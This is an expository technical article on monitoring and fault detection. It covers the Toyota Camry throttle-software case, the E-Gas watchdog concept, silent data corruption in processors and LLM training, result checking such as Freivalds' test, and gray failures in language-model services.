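Toyota had also built in five fail-safe modes, from limited power to shutting the engine off, but all five ran inside Task X and would have stopped with it. Koopman's general rule is that if faults can spread freely within part of a system, that part cannot guard against all of its own failures. The monitor chip had three further checks, but once Task X stopped, they had no independent information about what the driver wanted. They could compare the throttle with the command, so a throttle following a stale command would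 look normal.

The software also kept second copies of many important variables to detect corruption, but Barr found none for the throttle command. If a stray write or a flipped bit changed that command, the result was indistinguishable from the driver pressing the pedal.

As a simple remedy, Barr proposed that the monitor chip reset the main processor if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. At speed, the driver would barely notice the reset. The chip already had the inputs and spare memory, so Barr estimated that the change would add no cost per car. This is an output check because it compares the throttle's behavior with evidence of the driver's intention that does not pass through Task X.

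### What was shown, what was disputed and how the case ended

The tests showed that when Task X died, the driver could lose control of the throttle for half a minute or more without any fail-safe acting, but not that this had happened to Bookout. Barr testified that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. He argued that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not, the standard of proof in a civil case. Besides the software, he relied on a witness account of Bookout braking, inspections that found no mechanical problem, and photographs that showed no sign of a trapped pedal. Koopman adds that 150 feet of skid marks implied that the throttle was open while she braked.

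Toyota blamed driver error. Its lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. The company's software expert said that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic fault. A Toyota witness accepted that the software had bugs, as all software does, but said that what mattered was whether a bug was important. Bronstad (2013), in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*, reported that Toyota also asked the court in a related federal case to strike out Barr's report.

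Much therefore turned on the word "realistic". The testers could show what followed the death of Task X, but how often would a task die on the road? Barr pointed to six types of software defect that can corrupt memory, and found all of them in the Camry's code. Koopman made a rough estimate for hardware. He assumed 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours for each chip, and about 430,000 Camrys built in a year, each driven for an hour a day:

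430,000 × 365 ≈ 157 million hours per year

157 × 0.2 ≈ 31 dangerous faults per year

That is one every 11 or 12 days for a single model year. The estimate is good evidence that a large fleet will have hardware faults that nobody saw in development, but it is weaker evidence about this crash, because the rate comes from general figures for chips and a "dangerous" fault need not kill Task X or open the throttle. Koopman accepts that the fail-safes would catch some of these faults.

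Testing could not settle the matter either. With 24 tasks, each either running or dead, there are 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million, without counting differences in the car's speed or the driver's actions. Toyota had driven about 35 million miles in system tests and run 11 million hours of tests on separate software modules. Koopman estimates that this amounts to perhaps one or two hours per vehicle produced, while the cars would run thousands of times longer on the road.

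The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's estate. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. The remaining federal trials went on hold, and by mid-2014 Toyota was settling hundreds of cases. That year, Koopman wrote that the company still disputed that its throttle system was flawed.

Neither of Toyota's two larger payments involved a finding about the software. In December 2012, Toyota agreed to pay $1.6 billion to settle a class action over economic losses, while denying the claims. In March 2014, it accepted a $1.2 billion penalty in a criminal investigation into what it had told the public about floor mats and sticking pedals.

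The verdict shows that a jury of non-specialists who heard both sides thought the software explanation more likely than not. The criticism of the watchdog concerns the design rather than this one crash, so it does not depend on the verdict.

### The E-Gas concept, level by level

Barr said his proposed check was in line with E-Gas, a monitoring concept already available to the industry. Its full name is the Standardized E-Gas Monitoring Concept for Gasoline and Diesel Engine Control Units. Texas Instruments (2023), which makes chips for such systems, attributes the concept to a working group of the VDA, the German car industry association.

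The concept has one safety goal. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), a summary of the standard, the working group considered four hazards. It rated unintended acceleration as level B under ISO 26262 and left the other three (missing acceleration, unintended deceleration and missing deceleration) to ordinary quality management. The monitoring therefore caps the engine's torque, or turning force, but does not guarantee a minimum. It is a partial checker, and its designers recorded why they thought the unchecked properties did not need checking.

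Level 1, the doer, reads the pedal, takes requests from other systems such as cruise control and the gearbox, calculates the torque and sets the throttle and fuel. It also runs diagnostics on its own sensors and actuators.

Level 2 runs on the same computer and checks the result by another route. It calculates how much torque is permissible, estimates how much the engine is actually producing, and reacts if the second figure is too high for too long. Suppose the driver's pedal position calls for 40 newton-metres, and level 2 allows a margin of 25. Then

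permitted torque = 40 + 25 = 65 newton-metres

If the engine is producing 200, level 2 limits it or shuts it down. A different team should develop this calculation so that a mistake in level 1 does not recur in level 2. For the same reason, level 2 should use its own input signals where it can.

Level 2 needs the margin because it is simpler than level 1 and has less information. *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle* (Bederna, 2005), a patent granted to the car supplier Bosch, explains how the margin tends to grow. For example, level 1 may determine the exact end positions of a particular car's pedal, while level 2 has to allow for the largest deviation that any pedal could have. Every new function that affects power adds more such allowances. This is another instance of the permissiveness problem, because the monitor becomes less sensitive as the engine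 software becomes more elaborate.

Level 3 checks the computer on which the other two levels run. It needs a separate chip because a faulty processor may not report its own fault. The chip sends the main processor a question, usually a number that selects test data. The processor runs parts of its monitoring programs on the data and combines the results into an answer, which the chip compares with the stored correct answer. If the answer is wrong or missing, the chip can cut power to the throttle and fuel systems independently of the main processor.

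A faulty program is much less likely to satisfy a question-and-answer watchdog than a watchdog that only needs a regular reset signal, because a timer interrupt cannot compute the answer to a changing question. In the design Bederna describes, the monitoring module picks some questions at random and compares the results of the test calculations bit for bit.

The separate chip also has to be reliable. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's account of the method, lists the working group's requirements that this monitoring be simple and robust and that the shut-off paths be tested in every driving cycle. Without that test, the chip might detect a fault but fail to trigger the shut-off because its switch had stuck long before.

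### A dead task, a flipped bit and a wrong requirement

Suppose the level 1 task that calculates torque stops running, much as Task X might, and leaves its request stuck at 150 newton-metres. While the driver keeps the pedal down, the torque matches what the driver wants, so there is no fault to detect. When the driver lifts off, level 2 reads the pedal independently, reduces the permitted torque to its 25 newton-metre margin, and cuts the engine's power. If the request is stuck at only 20 newton-metres, pressing the pedal produces no more torque, and level 2 does not react because it only checks for too much torque. AUTOSAR's alive supervision would detect that the task had stopped in both cases.

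If the task that runs level 2 died instead, the engine would behave normally, but level 3 would detect the failure because the answers to the chip's questions depend on level 2's programs. The Camry's fail-safes, which ran inside Task X, lacked a dependable check of this kind. The car's monitor chip might not detect that Task X had died until the driver's foot left the brake.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it is. If level 1 has stored a torque command of 40 newton-metres, a single flipped bit can turn it into 168. Level 2 permits 65 and catches the error. A different flip turns 40 into 8, and the driver only loses power. A flip in level 2's own data is a bigger problem, because it could change the margin from 25 to 153. Level 2 would then permit 193 and accept the faulty command of 168. Level 3 catches this only if a memory test covers the damaged cell or a question happens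 to use the stored margin. Otherwise the fault stays dormant until level 1 also goes wrong, which is why the guidelines require the system to stay controllable when a new error occurs alongside a dormant one.

A bit flip that occurs before the signal reaches the two levels can also give both levels wrong input. Koopman criticised the Camry's design on these grounds, because the signals from its two accelerator sensors passed through the same input circuit on the monitor chip before reaching the main processor, so one fault there could corrupt both. Separate inputs for the two chips would have let them compare readings. A defect in the processor's arithmetic is even harder to detect, since some processors miscalculate only with particular data and can give the right answer to every test question.

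A wrong requirement can pass through all three levels. Suppose engineers specify that adaptive cruise control should return to its set speed whenever its radar loses the car ahead. On a tightly curving exit road, the radar loses the car ahead because of the bend, and the cruise control requests 150 newton-metres. Under the E-Gas guidelines, the computer that sends the request is responsible for its content, and the engine computer checks only that the message is intact and up to date. Level 1 delivers the torque. Level 2 treats the request as legitimate and raises the permitted torque to match. The processor is calculating correctly, so Level 3 finds no fault. Because no level intervenes, the only protection left is for the driver to brake.

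Level 2 can catch a coding mistake in level 1. If the function from the AUTOSAR example opens the throttle ten times too far, level 2 will calculate far more torque than the pedal position justifies and cut it. This is an advantage over timing supervision, but it depends on the two levels having been developed separately. If both teams copied the faulty scaling constant from the same document, both calculations would be wrong in the same way.

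In Bederna's patent, a health check can replace the output check. Maintaining level 2 is expensive because each new function that affects power needs a matching monitor, so Bederna proposes omitting the separate monitoring calculation. Copies of level 1's own programs would instead run on test data, and the separate chip would check the results. The patent states explicitly that this monitors only hardware faults. Engineers would look for errors in the specification or software during development, by checking one another's work and comparing the results with a simulation. The tenfold throttle error would pass the chip's check if the stored answers came from the same faulty program. The patent also allows designers to keep the old level 2.

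### From engines to automated driving

Texas Instruments suggests that designers may use the E-Gas architecture for other systems if it suits their timing, environment and means of diagnosis. *EGAS Architecture Concept* applies it to a converter that supplies an electric car's low-voltage equipment, and recommends it for level B and below. One reason for that limit is that the concept usually ends in a shutdown, which suits an engine in a human-driven car better than an automated car.

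*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) applies some of the same ideas to a car that must keep driving. One layer of monitors supervises the computers, and a central controller checks the others with a challenge-response protocol, another name for the question-and-answer method. Sensor faults, including missed objects and "ghost" objects that are not there, need other measures, such as combining different types of sensor or comparing the result with an independent safety channel.

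The question-and-answer part transfers easily to automated cars because it tests the computer, regardless of what the computer is used for. Level 2 is much harder to transfer. In an engine controller, the pedal position is a readily available and independent guide to how much torque is reasonable, and a short program can turn it into a limit. An automated car has no such pedal input. To judge whether the car's planned path is reasonable, a monitor needs its own information about the road, and obtaining that is a large part of the doer's job.

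## Processors that pass their tests and still miscalculate

The monitoring chip in an engine computer tests the main processor by giving it problems with known answers. Companies with large data centres run much longer tests of the same kind on their processors, and a few processors pass them and still give wrong results. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The processor reports no error, and the program continues with the wrong result.

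Error-correcting codes are the standard protection for data in memory. They store a few extra bits with each piece of data, which the hardware uses to repair one flipped bit or detect two. But *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that these codes cannot detect an error that occurs during a calculation. If a processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with the correct extra bits for 5.

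*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard such errors are to trace. A storage program at Alibaba's cloud business kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksum, which normally means the data is damaged. After weeks of debugging, engineers found that one processor sometimes miscalculated the checksum. At Meta, a machine sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

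### Why tests miss the defect

Some chips leave the factory with a defect, and others develop one as their circuits wear out. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a system for generating processor tests, calls these electrical defects and distinguishes them from logic bugs, which are errors in the design and so affect every chip made from it. The system runs its tests on many cores (the units of a processor that execute programs) and compares the results. This exposes a defective core, because its results differ from those of the other cores, but would miss a logic bug that gives every core the same wrong result.

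Defects escape partly because testing time is limited. According to Meta (2022), the vendor tests a processor or server for a few hours, and the company that assembles the system tests it for a couple of days at best. A single instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A test that tried a billion pairs every second for two days would cover fewer than one in a trillion trillion of them. Engineers choose test values that are likely to expose faults, so the tests catch more defects than this fraction suggests, but they still leave almost all pairs untested.

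The right instruction and the right data may not be enough to trigger a fault. Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors and found that the error rate on six of them rose exponentially with temperature. In one case, a test produced errors only above 59°C. The processor idled at about 45°C, and 59°C was well within its permitted range, yet several days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. Errors also depend on how heavily a program uses the faulty instruction. On the same processor, only two of the seven test programs that used a defective instruction produced errors.

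One processor failed a test only if a more strenuous test had run first and heated the chip. On another, a newer version of the test software was worse at finding the defect because it ran more efficiently and produced less heat, which made errors rarer.

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), a paper about Meta's data centres, lists age as another factor. Factory tests cannot find defects that develop later, so companies also have to test processors already in service.

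### What Google, Meta and Alibaba found

Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in 2021. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju and other Google engineers wrote that most system software relies on processors to stop when they fail, much as the driverless-vehicle argument relied on the autonomy layer to fail silent. They had found cores that kept running and occasionally miscalculated, which they called "mercurial". Neither company gave an exact defect rate. Wang and colleagues, who quote both companies' estimates, suggest business reasons may explain this, and give a precise figure for Alibaba.

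| Company | Fleet | Method | Faulty processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Size not given | Investigating errors that manufacturing tests had missed | A few cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Tracing a fault in a live application, then running a large library of tests | Hundreds |
| Alibaba | Over one million processors in 28 data centres | 633 test programs, run before and during service over 32 months | 3.61 per 10,000 |

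Alibaba's reported defect rate is about one processor in 2,800. SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, puts the figure for the three companies at about one in 1,000. The difference may come partly from the tests, since a fleet's measured rate depends on which defects its tests can find. Wang and colleagues know of corruptions that their test programs missed, so Alibaba's true rate could be higher. Rates for the nine chip designs in the fleet ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 processors, with no downward trend in newer designs.

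Tests before service found about 90% of Alibaba's faulty processors. The rest, 0.348 per 10,000 processors, passed those tests, and some also passed several rounds of regular testing before failing one. At that rate, a company with 100,000 processors would put three or four into service that later turned out to be faulty. A single faulty processor at Alibaba caused a service to falsely report 26 data errors in about four and a half hours.

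Alibaba tested each processor in service every three months, and a full round took over ten hours. In one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues therefore built Farron, a system that spends most of the testing time on programs that have found faults before. It cut a round to about an hour and, on six processors known to be faulty, found a larger share of the known errors. Farron also briefly reduces the workload when a processor gets unusually hot, which makes faults that occur only at high temperatures less likely to appear. This is useful even if nobody has found the fault.

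Meta takes machines in its fleet out of service for thorough testing and also runs very short tests alongside normal work. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reports that the short tests would find 70% of the fleet's corruptions within 15 days. The rest need the thorough tests, which each machine undergoes about once every six months, so a faulty processor could miscalculate for months before anyone noticed. The 70% is a kind of diagnostic coverage, and like other coverage figures it leaves out faults that neither test finds, because nobody can count them.

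In a later article, *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, Wang and Zhang still describe the existing strategies as inefficient, partly because those strategies rely on assumptions that do not fully match how data centres operate.

### Wrong arithmetic in language-model training

Silent corruption also occurs in AI accelerators, the chips that carry out most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite two examples from large training runs. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption.

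Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, the forward pass runs the model on some text and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which indicates how much to change each weight and in which direction. In a large run, many chips process different texts and combine their gradients, so an error on one chip can alter every copy of the model.

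Ma and colleagues studied real defects. A cloud company lent them 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy node and trained identical models on both, using software that ran every instruction in the same order. Any two healthy nodes gave exactly the same results, so every difference within a pair was due to corruption.

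They compared the nodes at three levels. To find where errors arose, they compared the output of each part of the model on a faulty node and a healthy one, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy node's so that errors could not build up. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values coming out of the attention layers in the forward pass were wrong. On several others, fewer than one in a hundred million were wrong, and three nodes made no errors in this experiment. Some of the wrong values were hundreds of times too large or too small.

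For the gradients, they let errors accumulate within a training step and then reset the faulty node's weights. The gradient error was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

Finally, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the faulty nodes and let the errors accumulate. In training from scratch, the loss on every faulty node stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, while the faulty node's weights drifted steadily away from the healthy node's. One node made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most nodes, however often the nodes miscalculated. Ma and colleagues infer that a small error can push training onto a different path, and that training itself then increases the difference between the models.

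Different weights do not necessarily make a model less accurate. When the same group trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, further on six question-answering tasks, most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. The answers differed about as much as they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on two of the six tasks, one node produced a model that got every question wrong, while the healthy node's model scored 91% and 87%. On the first of these tasks, the loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover.

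Engineers usually watch the loss to judge whether training is going well. In these experiments the loss, rather like a heartbeat, could look normal for a long time while the chips were miscalculating. The harm was probably greater than one bad node would do in a large run, because here a faulty node did all of the training. Every faulty node in the study had failed the tests, so the results are not evidence about faulty nodes that pass them.

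Those tests put the chips and the connections between them under heavy load, and they include a short language-model training run whose results the company compares with stored correct values. The company runs the tests when it installs a node and again when a customer returns it. It cannot run them while a customer is using the node, so a node in a large training run can go months without being tested this way. Some of the 15 nodes passed at first and failed only after customers had used them for training.

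#### Where an error does the most damage

Real defects are hard to control, so other researchers create errors deliberately. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions while training small models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. They compared each run with an error-free run that started from the same random seed. Computers store a fractional number as digits multiplied by a power of two, and only flips in the bits for the power measurably affected the loss. Errors in the forward pass mostly faded, but errors in the backward pass could be severe. In some runs, the overall size of the gradient, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

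Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found more lasting damage from errors in the forward pass. They corrupted the output of one part of a small model at a time, changing 100,000 values in 1% of the training steps. The most damaging errors were in the calculation of queries and keys, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. These errors barely changed the loss at first but left the largest change at the end. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused a bigger jump that soon faded. A likely reason is that a later step converts the query and key results into proportions that add up to one, so the output has a normal size even when the model is drawing on the wrong words.

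Two differences between the studies may explain why they disagree. Xia and colleagues corrupted far more values at once. Their repeated error-free runs also ended with losses within about 0.0005 of each other, while Altenbernd and colleagues compared their results with a variation of 0.006 between random seeds. Altenbernd and colleagues could therefore have missed effects that Xia and colleagues could measure.

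Artificial errors may also differ from real ones. In Alibaba's faulty processors, most bit flips in floating-point numbers were in the mantissa, which holds the number's digits, and 99.9% of the errors in 64-bit numbers changed the value by less than 0.02%. Altenbernd and colleagues saw no noticeable effect on the training loss from flips of this kind. The comparison is loose, because Alibaba's chips were ordinary processors and training uses 16-bit numbers with far fewer digits. Still, small errors are the hardest to detect with a check that only flags implausible values.

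### Recomputing the answer

Testing a chip uses its past behaviour to predict its later behaviour. A chip that passed at 50°C on Monday may be running at 65°C on Thursday with different data. In their work on validating computations, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that microprocessors are no longer entirely reliable. If so, it makes sense to check the results themselves.

The obvious way to catch a miscalculation is to do the calculation twice. TrainSDC does this for the queries and keys, comparing short fingerprints of the two results, and uses monitoring that takes less computation elsewhere. In tests on two small models, the whole system increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one.

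Repeating a calculation on the same chip works if the fault is momentary, as Xia and colleagues assume. It is less reliable against a permanent defect, because the chip might give the same wrong answer twice. Wang and colleagues found that a faulty processor running a given test tended to flip the same bits each time, and that some defects produced hundreds of errors a minute.

Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare node repeat one working node's calculations at each training step and compare the gradients. Google used a similar arrangement for Gemini, with spare machines that scanned for corruption. With 1,000 groups of chips working in parallel and one spare group, the spare would check each working group about once every 1,000 steps. These checks would soon catch a frequent fault but could easily miss a rare one. Checking every group at every step would require twice the hardware.

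### Freivalds' test

Checking the answer to some calculations takes much less computation than repeating them. Matrix multiplication is one example, and the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for it in 1977. Matrix multiplication takes up between 43% and 97% of the running time of language-model workloads, according to figures that Altenbernd and colleagues cite.

Suppose a processor multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns C. The checker chooses a vector r of n entries, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. It accepts C if

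A(Br) = Cr

If C is the correct product, the two sides are always equal. If C is wrong, they differ with probability at least 1/2.

Take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

AB = [19 22; 43 50]

A flipped bit turns the 50 into 58, so the processor returns C = [19 22; 43 58]. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
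| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 58) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 101) | Fail |

To prove this for matrices of any size, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. When the checker multiplies row i of D by r, it gets d × rⱼ plus a sum that does not depend on rⱼ. The total differs by d between rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1, so it cannot be zero in both cases. At least one of these two equally likely values therefore exposes the error.

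If the checker repeats the test with a new random vector each time, a wrong product passes k trials with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ. For 20 trials, this probability is less than one in a million.

Each trial needs less arithmetic because it never multiplies two full matrices. The ordinary method of computing AB needs n³ multiplications, while one trial needs about 3n². For n = 4,096, that is 69 billion versus 50 million, so 20 trials need about 1.5% as much arithmetic as repeating the multiplication. The saving in time is smaller on real chips, because fetching a large matrix from memory takes time however little arithmetic follows.

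The guarantee holds for any wrong product, whatever went wrong inside the chip. It holds even against the malicious doer from the earlier thought experiment, provided that the checker chooses r after receiving C, because the doer then cannot prepare for r. By contrast, a malicious processor could pass a fixed set of test questions by storing the answers in advance.

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests, known as result checking. Their checker receives a program, an input and the program's answer, and it may also run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and reject it if the answer to this particular input is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be substantially faster than any program that solves the problem, so that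 it can't just solve the problem again and is less likely to share a mistake with the program.

### Checksums inside the matrices

Huang and Abraham proposed a related method in 1984, now called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Before the multiplication, the computer adds a row to A that contains the sum of each column, and a column to B that contains the sum of each row. With the matrices above, A gains the row (4, 6) and B gains the column (11, 15). Their product is

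| | | Row sum |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 22 | 41 |
| 43 | 50 | 93 |
| **62** | **72** | **134** |

The product's extra column should contain the sum of each row, and its extra row the sum of each column, and here they do. If the processor gets 58 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93 and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column meet. Both sums are too large by 8, so the computer can subtract 8 from that entry to get the right answer without repeating the multiplication.

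The column of row sums amounts to Freivalds' test with r fixed at (1, 1), which loses the test's guarantee. If two errors in a row cancel out, the row sum will always be right, and only the column sums can reveal the errors. Four errors at the corners of a rectangle can cancel in both the row and column sums. Random vectors would expose such a pattern at least half the time.

This method did badly when Ma and colleagues tried it on their 15 faulty nodes, though it looks well suited to language-model training. Their check, which used the row sums, raised frequent alarms on only one node and found few or no errors on the others.

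One possible reason is rounding. Computers round fractional numbers, so the two sides of the check rarely match exactly, and the checker has to allow a margin. Large errors in a small share of the values may still change a row's sum by less than that margin. The 16-bit format common in training makes this worse. The usual formula for the margin assumes that the rounding error of a single operation, multiplied by the number of terms in each sum, is at most 0.01. With 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for the 16-bit format. Ma and colleagues used 32-bit numbers for their experiment because the check raised false alarms on healthy nodes in the 16-bit format. Rounding is also a problem for Freivalds' test, whose guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

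Another possibility is that the check itself made errors rarer, because the additional work left the accelerators less busy. The group saw a similar effect in its main experiments. One node made errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but hardly any when they compared the output of every part of the model.

The errors may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. Checksums work for multiplication because the product of a sum equals the sum of the products. Most other functions, such as squaring, lack this property: (2 + 3)² is 25, while 2² + 3² is 13. Altenbernd and colleagues note that suitable checks for non-linear operations are difficult or impossible to define, so a checksum scheme protects only part of the training calculation. Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputation may be the best way to detect silent corruption reliably.

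### Answers with a proof attached

A certifying algorithm makes its answer easier to check by returning a proof with it. The proof must be easier to check than the problem is to solve. Otherwise any algorithm would qualify, since the checker could rerun it.

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. A checker can confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but this does not rule out a larger divisor. A certifying program would also return the numbers 4 and −5, because

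4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. The check takes only a few multiplications and divisions, and it does not depend on how the program found the 4 and the −5.

A certificate can also support a negative answer. For example, a program might try to divide workers between two shifts so that no two who dislike each other work together. If it succeeds, the list of shifts is the proof. If it reports that no such division exists, it can return a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom dislikes the next. If Ann dislikes Ben, Ben dislikes Carl and Carl dislikes Ann, two of them must share a shift. The checker only has to confirm that the ring has an odd number of people and that each one dislikes the next.

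Jackson and colleagues apply a similar idea to cars, whose planners would have to supply a certificate for each action. The method needs a precise definition of a correct answer and a proof short enough to be worth checking, and many useful outputs of machine-learned systems have neither.

### A faulty checker and the wrong matrices

Each of these methods relies on arithmetic that a faulty processor can also get wrong. Alibaba's processor with the broken checksum instruction raised alarms about good data. Missing a real error is more dangerous. If a processor miscalculates a result and then computes the checksum from that wrong result, the two will match. Wang and colleagues add that common checksum programs make heavy use of vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and are among the features most prone to silent errors.

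A checker should therefore run on different hardware from the computation it checks, and Ma and colleagues made all their comparisons on the healthy node. Freivalds' test makes this practical because the second chip has much less arithmetic to do. The second chip might be faulty too, but the first chip's error would go unnoticed only if the second failed at the same time and in a way that hid it.

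Even a perfect checker confirms only the property it tests. Suppose a fault changes the 8 in matrix B to 0 before the multiplication begins. The processor correctly multiplies A by [5 6; 7 0] and returns [19 6; 43 18]. If the checker uses the same damaged copy of B, this product passes Freivalds' test with every vector. A program that loads last month's weights would also pass, as would miscompiled model code that multiplies the wrong pair of matrices.

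## Language-model services that respond normally and give wrong output

In August 2025, miscompiled code was one of three faults that degraded some answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The affected servers still returned answers, and users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it.

### What a cloud health check measures

A company that runs a language model spreads users' requests over many servers. The load balancer, the program that distributes these requests, typically sends each server a small test request every few seconds. It keeps using a server that replies in time with a success code, and sends work elsewhere if the server is too slow or returns an error code.

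Vercel's *GPT 5.6 Terra*, a page about an OpenAI model available through Vercel, lists three health figures: the share of requests that succeed, the typical speed at which text arrives and the typical wait before it starts. None of these depends on the content of the text. OpenAI's incident notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (October 2026) includes a note that the company reports availability in aggregate across all models, customer tiers and error types, so trouble in one little-used model might barely change the figure.

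Degraded text passes these checks because the model produces it by the same process as correct text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a fault distorts the probabilities, the software still picks a token, usually just as quickly. The server then sends the finished answer with the usual success code.

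### Gray failure

Cloud engineers called this kind of problem "gray failure" before language models became popular. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, defines it as a state in which at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the system's own monitor finds it healthy. An "application" can be a program, a person or another system.

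| | Users find no problem | At least one user finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports no fault** | Working, perhaps with a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, which triggers a repair |

In one type of incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connections, for instance because of a driver bug. The monitor still received their heartbeats because a program on the host machine forwarded them internally. Nobody repaired the machines until a customer complained.

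A gray failure in a small part of a system can affect almost everyone. Suppose a web request triggers m messages, and each message crosses one of n network switches at random. If one switch is silently losing data, the chance that the request involves it is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ

With four switches and 20 messages, this is 99.7%. If the switch had crashed completely, the network would have routed messages around it.

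Huang and colleagues recommend that monitors measure something close to what users experience, but they think a cloud provider cannot do this fully because it cannot track how every customer uses the system. For a language model, the provider would have to know whether each answer was good.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of such failures, though it is the company's own account.

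The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some short requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. These requests got worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted more short requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

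Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had long runs of poor answers while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was far smaller, partly because each programmer sends many messages. A health check on the servers would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in which requests they received.

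The second fault came from a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces a status notice with matching dates that attributes the problem to an update of the software that runs the models. IsDown lists the incident as minor.

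The history of the third fault, the miscompilation, began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two steps could rank different tokens highest. In a simplified example, the highest probability is 0.5013. A 32-bit step keeps that value, but a 16-bit step rounds it to 0.5, because the 16-bit format has gaps of about 0.004 in this range. If the software keeps only tokens that reach 0.5013, it discards the most probable one.

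Anthropic's engineers wrote a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a second compiler bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method can make mistakes about improbable tokens, which hardly matter, but for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour.

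| Fault | Models | Share of requests | Duration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September, when Anthropic began installing a fix; completed on its own platform by 16 September |
| Improbable tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Miscompiled token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, to 12 September for Opus 3 |

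### Why the evaluations missed them

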